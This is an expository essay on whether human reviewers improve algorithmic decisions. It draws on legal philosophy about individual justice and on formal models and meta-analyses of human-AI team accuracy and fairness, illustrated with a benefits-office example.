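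Individual justice is different from consistency, the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. An office can be consistent without doing individual justice, for example by refusing everyone without a payslip. Both ideas go back to Aristotle, who also thought it impossible to make correct general statements about some matters. Computer scientists call one version of consistency individual fairness. Somebody defines how similar any two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, and similar applicants must then get similar outcomes. Binns argues that, despite its name, individual fairness still generalises about groups, because everyone with the same relevant features gets the same result.

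He also separates individual justice from egalitarian fairness, which concerns whether people suffer disadvantages they did not choose. He thinks egalitarian fairness is compatible with consistency, since deciding which applicants count as similar already requires a judgment about fairness. If a college believes that adversity lowers one group's entrance test scores by 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from another. In the same way, the benefits office could stop counting a late payslip against people with slow employers. That might reduce the six-point gap between groups A and B, but it would be another general rule, and the woman in hospital would still need someone to consider her case.

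Binns gives the occasional need for individual consideration as one reason to keep a human reviewer, who may be able to serve individual justice by examining what the algorithm leaves out. The reviewer must be able to obtain new facts and change the outcome, but this does not settle whether the reviewer should see every case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, suggests a test based on the stakes. For a simple, low-stakes decision such as an online fishing licence, it is enough that the applicant can soon appeal to a person. Most administrative decisions need reasons when officials make them, which is an argument for involving a person earlier. A refusal that leaves someone without rent money seems to belong in this second group.

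### Reviewers generalise too

Taken literally, the first step of Binns's argument sets a standard that no reviewer could meet. *Differences that make a difference*, a text on profiling and fairness, describes profiling as a universal feature of human cognition, from intuitive stereotypes to computer predictions. A reviewer who accepts the hospital's letter relies on the generalisation that such letters are usually genuine. He may have learned this from a few dozen files, far fewer than the thousands the system has.

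A 1943 experiment shows how such generalising can go wrong. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a simple formula with counsellors' judgment in predicting the grades of 162 American college freshmen. The formula used school rank and an aptitude test, while the counsellors also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions. The formula did slightly better. School rank and the aptitude test accounted for 31% of the variation in actual grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors relied on these two general indicators more heavily than the results justified, even though they had far more information about each student.

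Anyone with access to a scoring system can change one field, run it again and see whether the result changes. That test doesn't quite work on a human reviewer, who remembers the file and may sincerely give a reason that did not influence him. Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that other people's minds are as much black boxes as machine-learning systems are. Human judgment is therefore not reliably more transparent than an algorithm's.

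A more modest idea of individual treatment survives these objections. Cutts (2023), in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, argues that a decision-maker may use information about other people as long as she does not ignore relevant information about the person she is deciding about. A doctor allocating ventilators can rely on survival statistics, but she should notice that a particular older patient is healthy. On this view, the benefits office wrongs the woman by ignoring her hospital stay, but comparing her with other applicants is not wrong in itself.

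This version no longer claims that the reviewer must be human. As Huq points out, an organisation can give a machine individual evidence, and a human can rely on statistics. A language model can read a hospital's letter even if the application form has no field for it. The case for a human reviewer would then depend on what the office's actual system can take in, or on reasons unrelated to information.

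### Treatment as an individual in criminal law

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, also concludes that treating people as individuals is compatible with statistical prediction, but only under strict conditions. Risk scores in criminal justice rest on what she calls actuarial inference. If 60% of past defendants with certain features were arrested again, the tool gives a new defendant with those features a risk of about 60%. Critics object that this punishes him for what others did.

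She considers several explanations of what would be wrong with that. A right to personalised treatment can't be the answer, because an algorithm with many variables can tailor its output very closely to a person. A right to be presumed law-abiding explains why the police should not treat someone as a suspect on the basis of statistics, but not what is wrong with using statistics at sentencing, after a court has established guilt. She proposes instead that people are entitled to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and a lower average crime rate is not enough to justify them.

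She derives three conditions for any factor that a tool uses to predict crime. People must be able to control it, they must be able to know that the authorities use it, and any unavoidable burdens it creates must bring greater benefits to the people who bear them. These conditions exclude race, gender and age. They also exclude neighbourhood, income and education, whose use would further burden people who are already disadvantaged. She doubts that the remaining factors would predict street crime well, and considers white-collar crime a more promising use.

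The same right limits human decisions. Jorgensen's example is cash bail, where defendants stay in jail before trial unless they can pay a deposit, typically about $10,000, or eight months' income for the typical jailed defendant. A judge who studied each defendant closely before setting the amount would still place the heaviest burden on the poor. Her account therefore does not favor human reviewers as such, and adding an algorithm to human discretion does not necessarily help. She warns especially against telling judges that a high score is enough to justify a harsh decision but is not required for one. A biased judge could then be harsh to someone with a low score, and people the tool wrongly gave high scores could also be treated harshly.

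### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq begins with a case that seems to favour human review. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check. One conscientious person looked into the result and found that the check had flagged her by mistake.

Huq replies that we must assess a right to human review by its effect on everyone who uses it. Applicants with bad claims will ask for review too, and the reviewer cannot easily tell them from people like Catherine Taylor. Suppose 100 refused applicants all ask for review, and the system was wrong about 20 of them. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the good claims corrects 16 errors. If he also accepts 15% of the 80 bad claims, he creates 12 new errors, so the total falls from 20 to 16. If he accepts 25% of them, he creates 20, and the total rises to 24. Even then, review could be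 worthwhile if wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone.

Huq thinks human review generally increases errors, citing mainly cases where probation officers and similar officials overrode risk scores. Those officials were predicting reoffending, where an extra interview may add little. A reviewer who can confirm by telephone that someone was in hospital is more likely to improve the result. Huq also argues that new facts don't matter if the law already lists the relevant ones. If the benefits law requires last month's payslip, the hospital stay changes nothing. But if the law bases benefits on income, and the office only uses payslips as evidence of it, the stay matters a great deal.

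He also doubts that human decisions respect people's dignity more than automated ones do. An official who ranks an applicant in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike her, and she might prefer to deal with a machine. This is plausible for welfare applicants, who often face stigma, but it is at least as good a reason to give them a choice as to remove the reviewer.

Huq is more sympathetic to the demand for individual evidence when a decision assigns blame for something in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees that the screen is blue would have believed something else if it had been another colour. The owner, who is out and relies only on the nine-tenths figure, would have believed it was blue whatever its colour. If the office accused applicants of fraud on evidence like the owner's, honest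 applicants could not protect themselves by being honest, and the penalties would not deter anyone. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, so its absence gives the individual no right to complain. Jorgensen's account suggests otherwise, because a person who faces a penalty she could not have avoided by behaving well has a complaint of her own.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The machine decision would come from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. He would limit machines to predictions for which there is enough data and exclude decisions with an ethical element. He objects to "retail" review of single cases but accepts audits of the whole system. So he supports looking for patterns across cases but rejects a general right to have a person review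 a single case.

For Huq, the main question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and a mistake in her case does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. Someone who accepts individual justice would say the agency owed her an examination of her case even if the system had an excellent record, so more accurate systems would not resolve the disagreement.

### Cutts's objection to human supervision

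Courts and scholars often treat a human decision-maker as a sufficient safeguard against a doubtful algorithm. Cutts gives the example of Eric Loomis, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited assessments from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges could consider the scores as long as the scores were not the determinative factor, and that judges should receive a written warning about the tool's possible shortcomings and feel free to disagree with it.

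Cutts calls this an unhappy compromise. If the tool makes fewer errors than unaided humans and distributes them at least as fairly, judges should not override its predictions. If it does worse, they should not use it, because even a judge who has been warned that scores are sometimes wrong cannot know whether the score is wrong in a particular case, such as Loomis's.

This is a strong objection to unguided discretion, but it compares the system and the reviewer only across all cases. Either may be better at some recognisable kind of case. For example, the system might do better with complete applications and the reviewer with those that lack a document. The office could then send every incomplete application to the reviewer and follow the system for the rest. It could test this fixed rule, which would not depend on a reviewer's feeling that a score looks wrong.

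Cutts also objects to predicting what a person will do, even when the prediction is accurate. She argues that when society burdens some people to benefit others, it should wherever possible give them a chance to avoid the burden through their own choices. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that doctors use to predict misuse of painkillers, adds points for a family history of substance abuse and, for female patients only, for sexual abuse before adolescence. Some doctors have refused or withdrawn treatment because of high scores. A patient cannot avoid that result by acting differently. Cutts would have doctors and judges give no weight to a prediction that uses facts that should not count, because giving it less weight does not solve the problem.

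Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, and Cutts also puts the main safeguard before any single decision is made. Her conditions apply to humans too. Wisconsin courts may consider a defendant's educational background even without an algorithm, and she objects to imprisoning people because of poor school grades whether a human or an algorithm decides.

### Three links between oversight and fairness

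*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) reviews the literature on human oversight and the AI Act and identifies three claims that link oversight to fairness: that human overseers can reduce bias and errors, that they can make someone accountable, and that they can bring empathy and attention to context. These claims depend on accuracy to different degrees.

The claim about bias and errors is empirical. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a police officer who reviews an algorithm's analysis of airline passenger records before anyone investigates a traveller. If such officers leave the errors in place or add their own, the claim is false for that system, even if the rule was well intended. Corrêa and colleagues also mention that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

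Accountability could justify having a human reviewer even if the reviewer made decisions somewhat less accurate. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it pay compensation, whereas a doctor who confirms a wrong diagnosis can be held responsible. But the organisation that uses the system can be held responsible too, as when the Dutch regulator fined Uber for decisions in which no reviewer had taken part. Accountability therefore requires a responsible person or company, but not clearly a human in each case. Whether a named reviewer makes an organisation more careful is again an empirical question, and Green doubts that it does.

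Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of an undiagnosed condition or of siblings who need care, and offers extra time or support. One part of the empathy claim is that such conversations lead to fairer results, and evidence could refute it. Huq expects the opposite in state welfare offices, because officials who are free to respond with compassion are also free to act on prejudice, and he considers bias easier to correct centrally in a machine. One might also hold that a person in trouble deserves a hearing from someone who can understand her situation. This claim, like the claim of individual justice, would hold even if the hearing made decisions slightly worse.

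Anyone who defends a reviewer on these grounds has to justify any additional mistakes. In the benefits office, the system made 90 mistakes per 1,000 applications at its higher threshold. If adding reviewers raised this to 110, the defender would have to explain to the 20 additional people affected, or to the taxpayers who covered the wrong payments, why a human hearing was worth the extra mistakes. An increase to 91 would be easier to defend than an increase to 200.

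### Fair exceptions and unequal treatment

Even reviewers who deserve their discretion can produce unequal results. Suppose the benefits office has two branches, each with one reviewer, and 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have equally good explanations for a missing payslip. The reviewer in the north accepts 80% of these explanations, and the reviewer in the south accepts 50%. Each applies his own standard equally to both groups and can defend every decision. But 70 of the applicants from group A live in the north, compared with 30 from group B.

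The office will accept 71 explanations from group A (56 in the north and 15 in the south) and 59 from group B (24 and 35). That is a 12-point gap, although neither reviewer treats the groups differently. Finding it requires combining both branches' decisions, because neither reading the files one by one nor checking each reviewer separately for bias would reveal it.

Strict individual justice makes this harder to notice, because reviewers must not compare one applicant with another. Binns acknowledges that his position faces the challenges of accommodating individual justice alongside consistency and non-discrimination, and of dealing with the inequities that arise when human judgment enters some cases more than others.

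The office could assign applications to the two reviewers at random. That would remove the expected gap between the groups, but two applicants with the same story could still receive different answers. The office could instead require both reviewers to accept any letter from a hospital, which would bring their decisions closer together. But that would turn the exception into a rule, and an applicant who spent the month caring for a dying parent and has no hospital letter would again depend on a reviewer's willingness to look beyond that rule.

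## Formal models of when a team beats its better member

Whether reviewers remove more mistakes than they add is partly a matter of arithmetic, and researchers have worked out much of it without observing any reviewers. Their usual target is complementarity. With $L_H$, $L_A$ and $L_T$ for the average losses (the costs of errors) of the reviewer alone, the algorithm alone and the team, it can be written as

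$$L_T < \min(L_H, L_A)$$

If reviewers are right in 80% of cases on their own and in 83% with the system's help, but the system alone is right in 85%, the team does not beat its better member.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose the benefits office's system errs in 15% of cases and a reviewer in 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, of cases. At least one is right in the other 97%, so someone who always knew which to believe would reach 97% accuracy. If the reviewer instead errs wherever the system does, he can't correct any of its mistakes, and the team can't exceed the system's 85% accuracy.

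Most teams presumably fall somewhere in between. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that covers the whole range. For error rates $e_H$ and $e_A$, it is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_A + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the system's. It is zero if the errors are independent and rises as the two fail on more of the same cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 7.3% of the office's cases, and the ceiling drops to 92.7%. A reviewer who only reads the screen will tend to share the system's errors, because the same missing payslip misleads both. Telephoning the applicant lowers the correlation.

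*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined this condition on real-world forecasting questions. It reports that current models' errors do not naturally differ enough from people's, and that prompting the models to err differently had limited effect.

The ceiling applies to a team that chooses between two answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when more than two answers are possible, a team may settle on one that neither member first proposed.

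A high ceiling is also hard to reach. With independent errors, the reviewer and the system disagree on 290 of every 1,000 applications. The system is right in 170 of those and the reviewer in 120. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give 825 correct decisions, fewer than the 850 the system gets right alone. To beat the system, the office has to pick the right side in more than 170 of the 290 disagreements, or about 59%.

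Following whoever is more confident can produce worse decisions than either the reviewer or the system would make alone, even if both state their confidence honestly and accurately. Take 200 applications. In the first hundred, the system gives each applicant an 80% chance of qualifying, and 80 do qualify. The reviewer is certain about 70 who do qualify and two-thirds sure that the other 30 do not, and he is right about 20 of those 30. In the second hundred, they swap roles. Each of them alone gets 170 decisions right. An office that follows the more confident one gets only 160 right, because in each hundred they disagree on 30 applications, and the less confident one is right about 20 of them.

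Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. They consider members whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that outcomes a member gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Unless a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions essentially always follows the same member, it will in some situations do worse than the least accurate member. An office therefore needs to know how its reviewers' errors relate to the system's, as well as how accurate each is. The theorem still allows one safe kind of teamwork, in which one member catches the other's obvious errors.

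### The override rule

Suppose the system is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer overrides it in 100. In a yes-or-no decision, an override replaces a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. If 60 of the overrides are right, the office gains 60 correct decisions and loses 40, which gives 870. If only 40 are right, it ends up with 830. In general, $n$ overrides of which $k$ are right change the number of correct decisions by

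$$k - (n-k) = 2k - n$$

This is positive only if more than half of the overrides are right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this condition "Human Correction". They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for complementarity when the algorithm is the more accurate member and the team always keeps an answer on which both members agree. In one data set they analysed, radiologists diagnosed knee scans with help from a simulated AI. The radiologists kept their own diagnosis over the AI's in 440 cases and were right in 202 of them. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, but the AI alone reached 80%.

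A reviewer improves on the system only if more than half of his overrides are right. If he overrode this system at random, he would be right only 15% of the time, so he has to find cases in which it errs more than three times as often as usual. If the office buys a system that errs in 5% of cases, he has to find cases in which it errs more than ten times as often. A reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can therefore go from helping to harming when the software improves.

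The threshold of one half applies when both kinds of error are equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone, overriding a refusal is worthwhile when the reviewer is right more than a third of the time, but overriding an approval requires more than two-thirds. An office that judges its reviewers by a single override success rate would miss this difference.

### Fewer errors and a wider gap

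Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the system wrongly refuses 40 people in group A and 70 in group B. A reviewer who corrects 10 of these refusals in group A and 30 in group B leaves 30 wrongful refusals in A and 40 in B, so the gap between the groups narrows from 30 people to 10. If the reviewer corrects 20 in group A and 10 in group B, 20 remain in A and 60 in B. Total errors still fall, from 110 to 80, but the gap widens to 40.

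Every override in the second case is right, so the reviewer passes the override rule, but he still increases the disparity. The gap changes by the number of corrections in group A minus the number in group B, and he makes more corrections in group A. He finds half of the wrong refusals there but only one in seven in group B. If he found half in both groups, he would leave 20 wrong refusals in group A and 35 in group B, and the gap would be 15. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers reduce disparity therefore has to count the mistakes they leave uncorrected in each group.

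### When complementarity is possible

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi analyse accuracy and disparity together. They divide cases into types, called regimes, and give the human and the algorithm each a single error rate within a regime. They assume that the team's error rate in each regime depends only on those two rates and lies between them. It is therefore a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the human can vary by regime.

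In their example, a doctor grades a disease from 0 to 5. She is off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm by 0.50. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2.

| Scenario | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the wrong member | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
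| Relies on the right member | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, more contrasting errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

Only the last team achieves complementarity. The doctor in the middle row relies on the algorithm in the right places, but her strengths differ too little from the algorithm's to make up for its better average.

The model's assumptions rule out complementarity in two situations. First, if the algorithm is at least as good as the human on every type of case, mixing in the human's judgment cannot improve on the algorithm for any type. Second, if the human always gives the algorithm's score the same weight, such as 50%, the team's average error is a weighted average of the members' average errors, so it cannot be lower than both.

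The general condition, when the algorithm has the lower average error, is

$$(H-A)\cdot \mathbb{E}[w] < \mathrm{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a-\delta_h)$$

$H$ and $A$ are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, and $w$ is the weight on the human. $\delta_a$ and $\delta_h$ measure how far the algorithm's and the human's errors on a type of case are above or below their averages. The left side is the error added by giving weight to the human, who is the less accurate member. The right side is the error removed by giving her more weight where the algorithm is unusually weak and she is unusually strong. In the doctor's example, the error added is 0.125 in both the middle and last rows, while the error removed is 0.10 in the middle row and 0.175 in the last.

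The contrast in errors that makes complementarity possible also raises a fairness problem. The paper proves that a team with complementarity cannot have a lower error than the unaided human on every type of case. In the last row, the error for patients of type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types coincide with social groups, one group's error rises while the average falls. But social groups usually contain a mix of types. If half the patients in each of two groups were of type 1, both groups' average error would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. The theorem is a reason to check each group's results, but it doesn't show that the error must rise for some social group.

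Working as a team can also increase or reduce disparity. In the last row, the difference between the two types is 0.80 for the doctor and 0.60 for the algorithm, but 0.02 for the team. In another example in the paper, with three types of case, the team's average error is 0.40, against 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.68 for the human, but the difference between the team's best and worst types is slightly larger than either member's. This cannot happen if the human is at least as good as the algorithm on one of those two types and the algorithm is at least as good as the human on the other.

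### Learning to defer

The doctor's weights were given, whereas in learning to defer, a sorting arrangement, the system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a reviewer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a system passes on the cases it is unsure about at a fixed penalty per case. A fixed penalty makes sense if the reviewer is equally good at every case. But a system that is poor at detecting an unusual form of melanoma should still decide those cases if the doctor is even worse at them.

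The system is trained to minimise the total loss of the whole arrangement,

$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_A(i) + s_i\,\ell_H(i)\right]$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the system passes on case $i$ and 0 if it decides the case, and $\ell_A(i)$ and $\ell_H(i)$ are the losses of the system and the reviewer on that case. Madras and colleagues can also add a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates.

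They tested the method on health insurance records and on data about criminal defendants, with simulated reviewers. One kind of reviewer was accurate, another was strongly biased, and a third was inconsistent, making extra mistakes on one subgroup. Learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Even when the inconsistent reviewer was less accurate overall than the system, the best teams beat both members, because the system deferred fewer cases from the subgroup that the reviewer judged badly.

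However, the simulated judges had an unrealistic advantage. To represent a human's extra information, Madras and colleagues gave them data on whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of what they were supposed to predict. The experiments show that the method can use a reviewer's special knowledge, but not that real judges have knowledge this useful.

The method can also be unfair to individuals. If reviewers are prejudiced against group B, the system may protect that group by sending fewer of the group's cases to reviewers. The woman whose payslip is missing would then be less likely to reach a person who could telephone her, because the office's reviewers treat her group badly. If the system itself refused her, Article 22 would apply.

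Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises errors. Under this rule, the system hands a case to the reviewer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. For example, it hands over a case if its own answer has a 70% chance of being right and reviewers are right in 80% of such cases. Mozannar and Sontag also designed a training method that would arrive at this rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

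Their method trains the part that makes predictions together with the part that passes cases to the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is excellent with self-employed applicants, and the system is too simple to predict well for everyone. If the system were trained alone, it would compromise between the self-employed and employees. Joint training lets it leave the self-employed to the reviewer and specialise in employees. In simulations of this kind, the team was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one whose parts were trained separately and then had their confidence compared.

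Another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests shows that deferral can increase discrimination. They trained a system to detect hate speech and offensive language in 24,783 tweets, and measured discrimination as the difference in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the system alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When a confidence-based rule divided the tweets between them, the difference rose to 0.449. With a reviewer who was less accurate on tweets that were not in African-American English, it fell to 0.151. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not discriminate significantly less than the confidence-based rule. An office that adds an even-handed reviewer to a biased system therefore cannot assume that discrimination will fall somewhere between their separate levels.

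Fairness is a side issue in much of this research. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its method sets no explicit fairness constraints, and warns that the pattern of cases a lender defers could reveal demographic information. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies deferral together with fairness between subgroups, without assuming that a new patient's subgroup is available to the system.

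### Cases that look alike to the algorithm

A reviewer may know something useful even if he is less accurate overall. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for such knowledge among cases that the available algorithms cannot tell apart. They call a set of cases $S$ indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ in a chosen class,

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

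$X$ is the recorded data, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Within the set, no model's predictions have more than a weak linear relationship with $Y$. The method divides all cases into such sets and measures whether the reviewer's judgments correlate with $Y$ in each one. It uses the judgments to adjust the prediction only in the sets where they do.

If 100 applicants have identical records, all missing a payslip, and half of them qualify, the best any algorithm can do is give each a 50% chance. Its average squared error is then 0.25. A reviewer telephones them all and is right about 80% of those who qualify and 80% of those who don't, so the covariance between his answers and the truth is 0.15. Alur and colleagues prove that using a reviewer's judgments in this way reduces the squared error by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance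 for the tolerance. In this example the reduction is 0.09, so the error falls to 0.16.

They applied the idea to detecting partially or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as eight leading algorithms. But all eight algorithms classified 148 of the X-rays as showing a collapsed lung, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in this set. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a doctor who could also examine the patient might add more.

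The radiologists also missed some of the sick patients, and the published rates imply that 106 of the 148 were sick. One radiologist departed from the algorithms 35 times and was right 18 times, barely enough to satisfy the override rule. Another departed 49 times and was right 20 times. All three did better than the algorithms on a measure of how well predictions separate sick from healthy patients, but letting the second radiologist decide those 49 cases would have increased the number of errors. A reviewer's judgment can therefore be worth including in a prediction even when it isn't reliable enough to replace the algorithm's.

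Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimizes a single measure of accuracy and assumes that conditions do not change. It is not designed to ensure fairness between groups.

### Reviewers who tire or react to the score

Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that a reviewer's accuracy is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models human performance as declining with workload, and accounts for this when deciding whether to hand over a case. If a reviewer is right 80% of the time in the morning and 70% after sixty files, a system with a 75% chance of being right on a case should hand it over in the morning but keep it after the sixty files. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts whose performance changes over time.

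A reviewer may also change his mind because he sees the algorithm's score. Learning to defer avoids this by not showing him the score, but advice can only improve his decisions if it sometimes changes his mind. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model people who treat a system's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. Suppose 10% of applicants do not qualify, and a missing payslip triples the odds of this, raising the probability to 25%. If the system gives a high score only because of the same missing payslip, the score adds no information. A reviewer who treats it as new evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50%.

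In this model, a score helps a reviewer only if its new information outweighs the harm from this double counting. When the reviewer and the system share little evidence, even a weak system helps him. With more overlap, a weak system makes his decisions worse, and the office should hide the score until the system improves. When they share most of their evidence, showing him the score is never the best choice, and the office should use either the unaided reviewer or the system alone. If systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the system alone eventually gives the best decisions at every level of overlap.

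These models also leave out the reviewer's incentives. An office may discipline a reviewer for paying someone who did not qualify but never notice when he refuses someone who did. He then has a reason to confirm refusals he doubts, so his decisions no longer reflect what he knows. The models barely cover larger organisations either. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that existing formal work concentrates on one human and one AI, although the order in which several people and systems handle a case can affect the result.

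Applying any of these results requires knowing which past decisions were right, but the decision itself often makes that hard to find out. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The benefits office can investigate more easily, but if it looks only at refusals that people appeal, it will miss wrongly refused applicants who didn't appeal. It would have to establish the facts independently for a random sample of its overrides to find out whether more than half are right. It would also need a sample of the decisions its reviewers left alone to find out which mistakes they miss in each group.

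## Controlled experiments on accuracy

Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing cases whose right answers they already know. They can then compare the accuracy of people alone, the system alone, and people with the system's help. They need all three figures to tell whether the combination is more accurate than either alone.

### Hedges' g

One experiment may report the percentage of correct answers, another the minutes taken and a third a quality rating. To pool such results, researchers convert each one into an effect size, often Hedges' $g$:

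$$g = J \times \frac{M_T - M_B}{s}$$

$M_T$ is the team's average score, $M_B$ is the average of whatever the team is compared with, and $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. $J$ is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 benefits reviewers average 80% accuracy alone, another 20 average 84% with the system, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference is half a standard deviation, and the correction lowers it to a $g$ of 0.49.

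A positive $g$ against people working alone means that the system helped them, but the combination shows complementarity only if $g$ is positive against whichever performs better alone, the people or the system.

### The 2024 review

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

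People with a system did better than people without one ($g$ = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person outscored about 74% of unassisted people. But the teams did worse than the better of the person or the system alone ($g$ = −0.23). With a spread of 8 points, as in the invented example, they would lose nearly two percentage points of accuracy.

The results varied widely between experiments, and much depended on whether people or the system performed better alone. Where people were better, the teams outperformed both people alone and the system alone ($g$ = 0.46). Where the system was better, the teams did worse than the system alone ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that had the same interface, the same pool of participants and the same AI accuracy (73%).

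| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Deciding whether a hotel review is fake is a yes-or-no choice, so the override rule applies. For every 100 reviews, participants overrode a correct AI answer about four more times than they corrected a wrong one. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy alone cannot explain the difference between them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

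Results also depended on the type of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.27). Approving or refusing a benefit is a choice of this kind. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive ($g$ = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to whether teams beat their better member.

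In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the review is mostly evidence about this arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive ($g$ = 0.22), but the margin of error ranged from a moderate loss to a large gain.

### AutoAnalysis

Most of these experiments predate today's large language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 2024 figures come from work with older, often simple systems and may not apply to current ones. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, using AI agents to find studies, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the analysis as new papers appear.

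To be accepted, a paper must report an original experiment in which people worked with generative AI. It must be in English, peer-reviewed, and include enough data to compare people with and without the AI. It does not have to test the AI alone. The agents started with 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions from every paper they accepted. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers.

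| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Mostly not generative | Generative AI only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against its better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Those in the last row overlap, so the figures do not establish that teams have become worse. The two sets of studies show the same pattern, though they have almost no papers in common. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20.

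The −0.35 also comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. In both analyses, small experiments tended to report larger benefits over unaided people, which may mean that some disappointing results went unpublished. The comparison with the better member showed no significant sign of this.

People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, which happened mainly in decision tasks. If an office compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones, it may therefore see the largest improvement in work that the system would do better alone.

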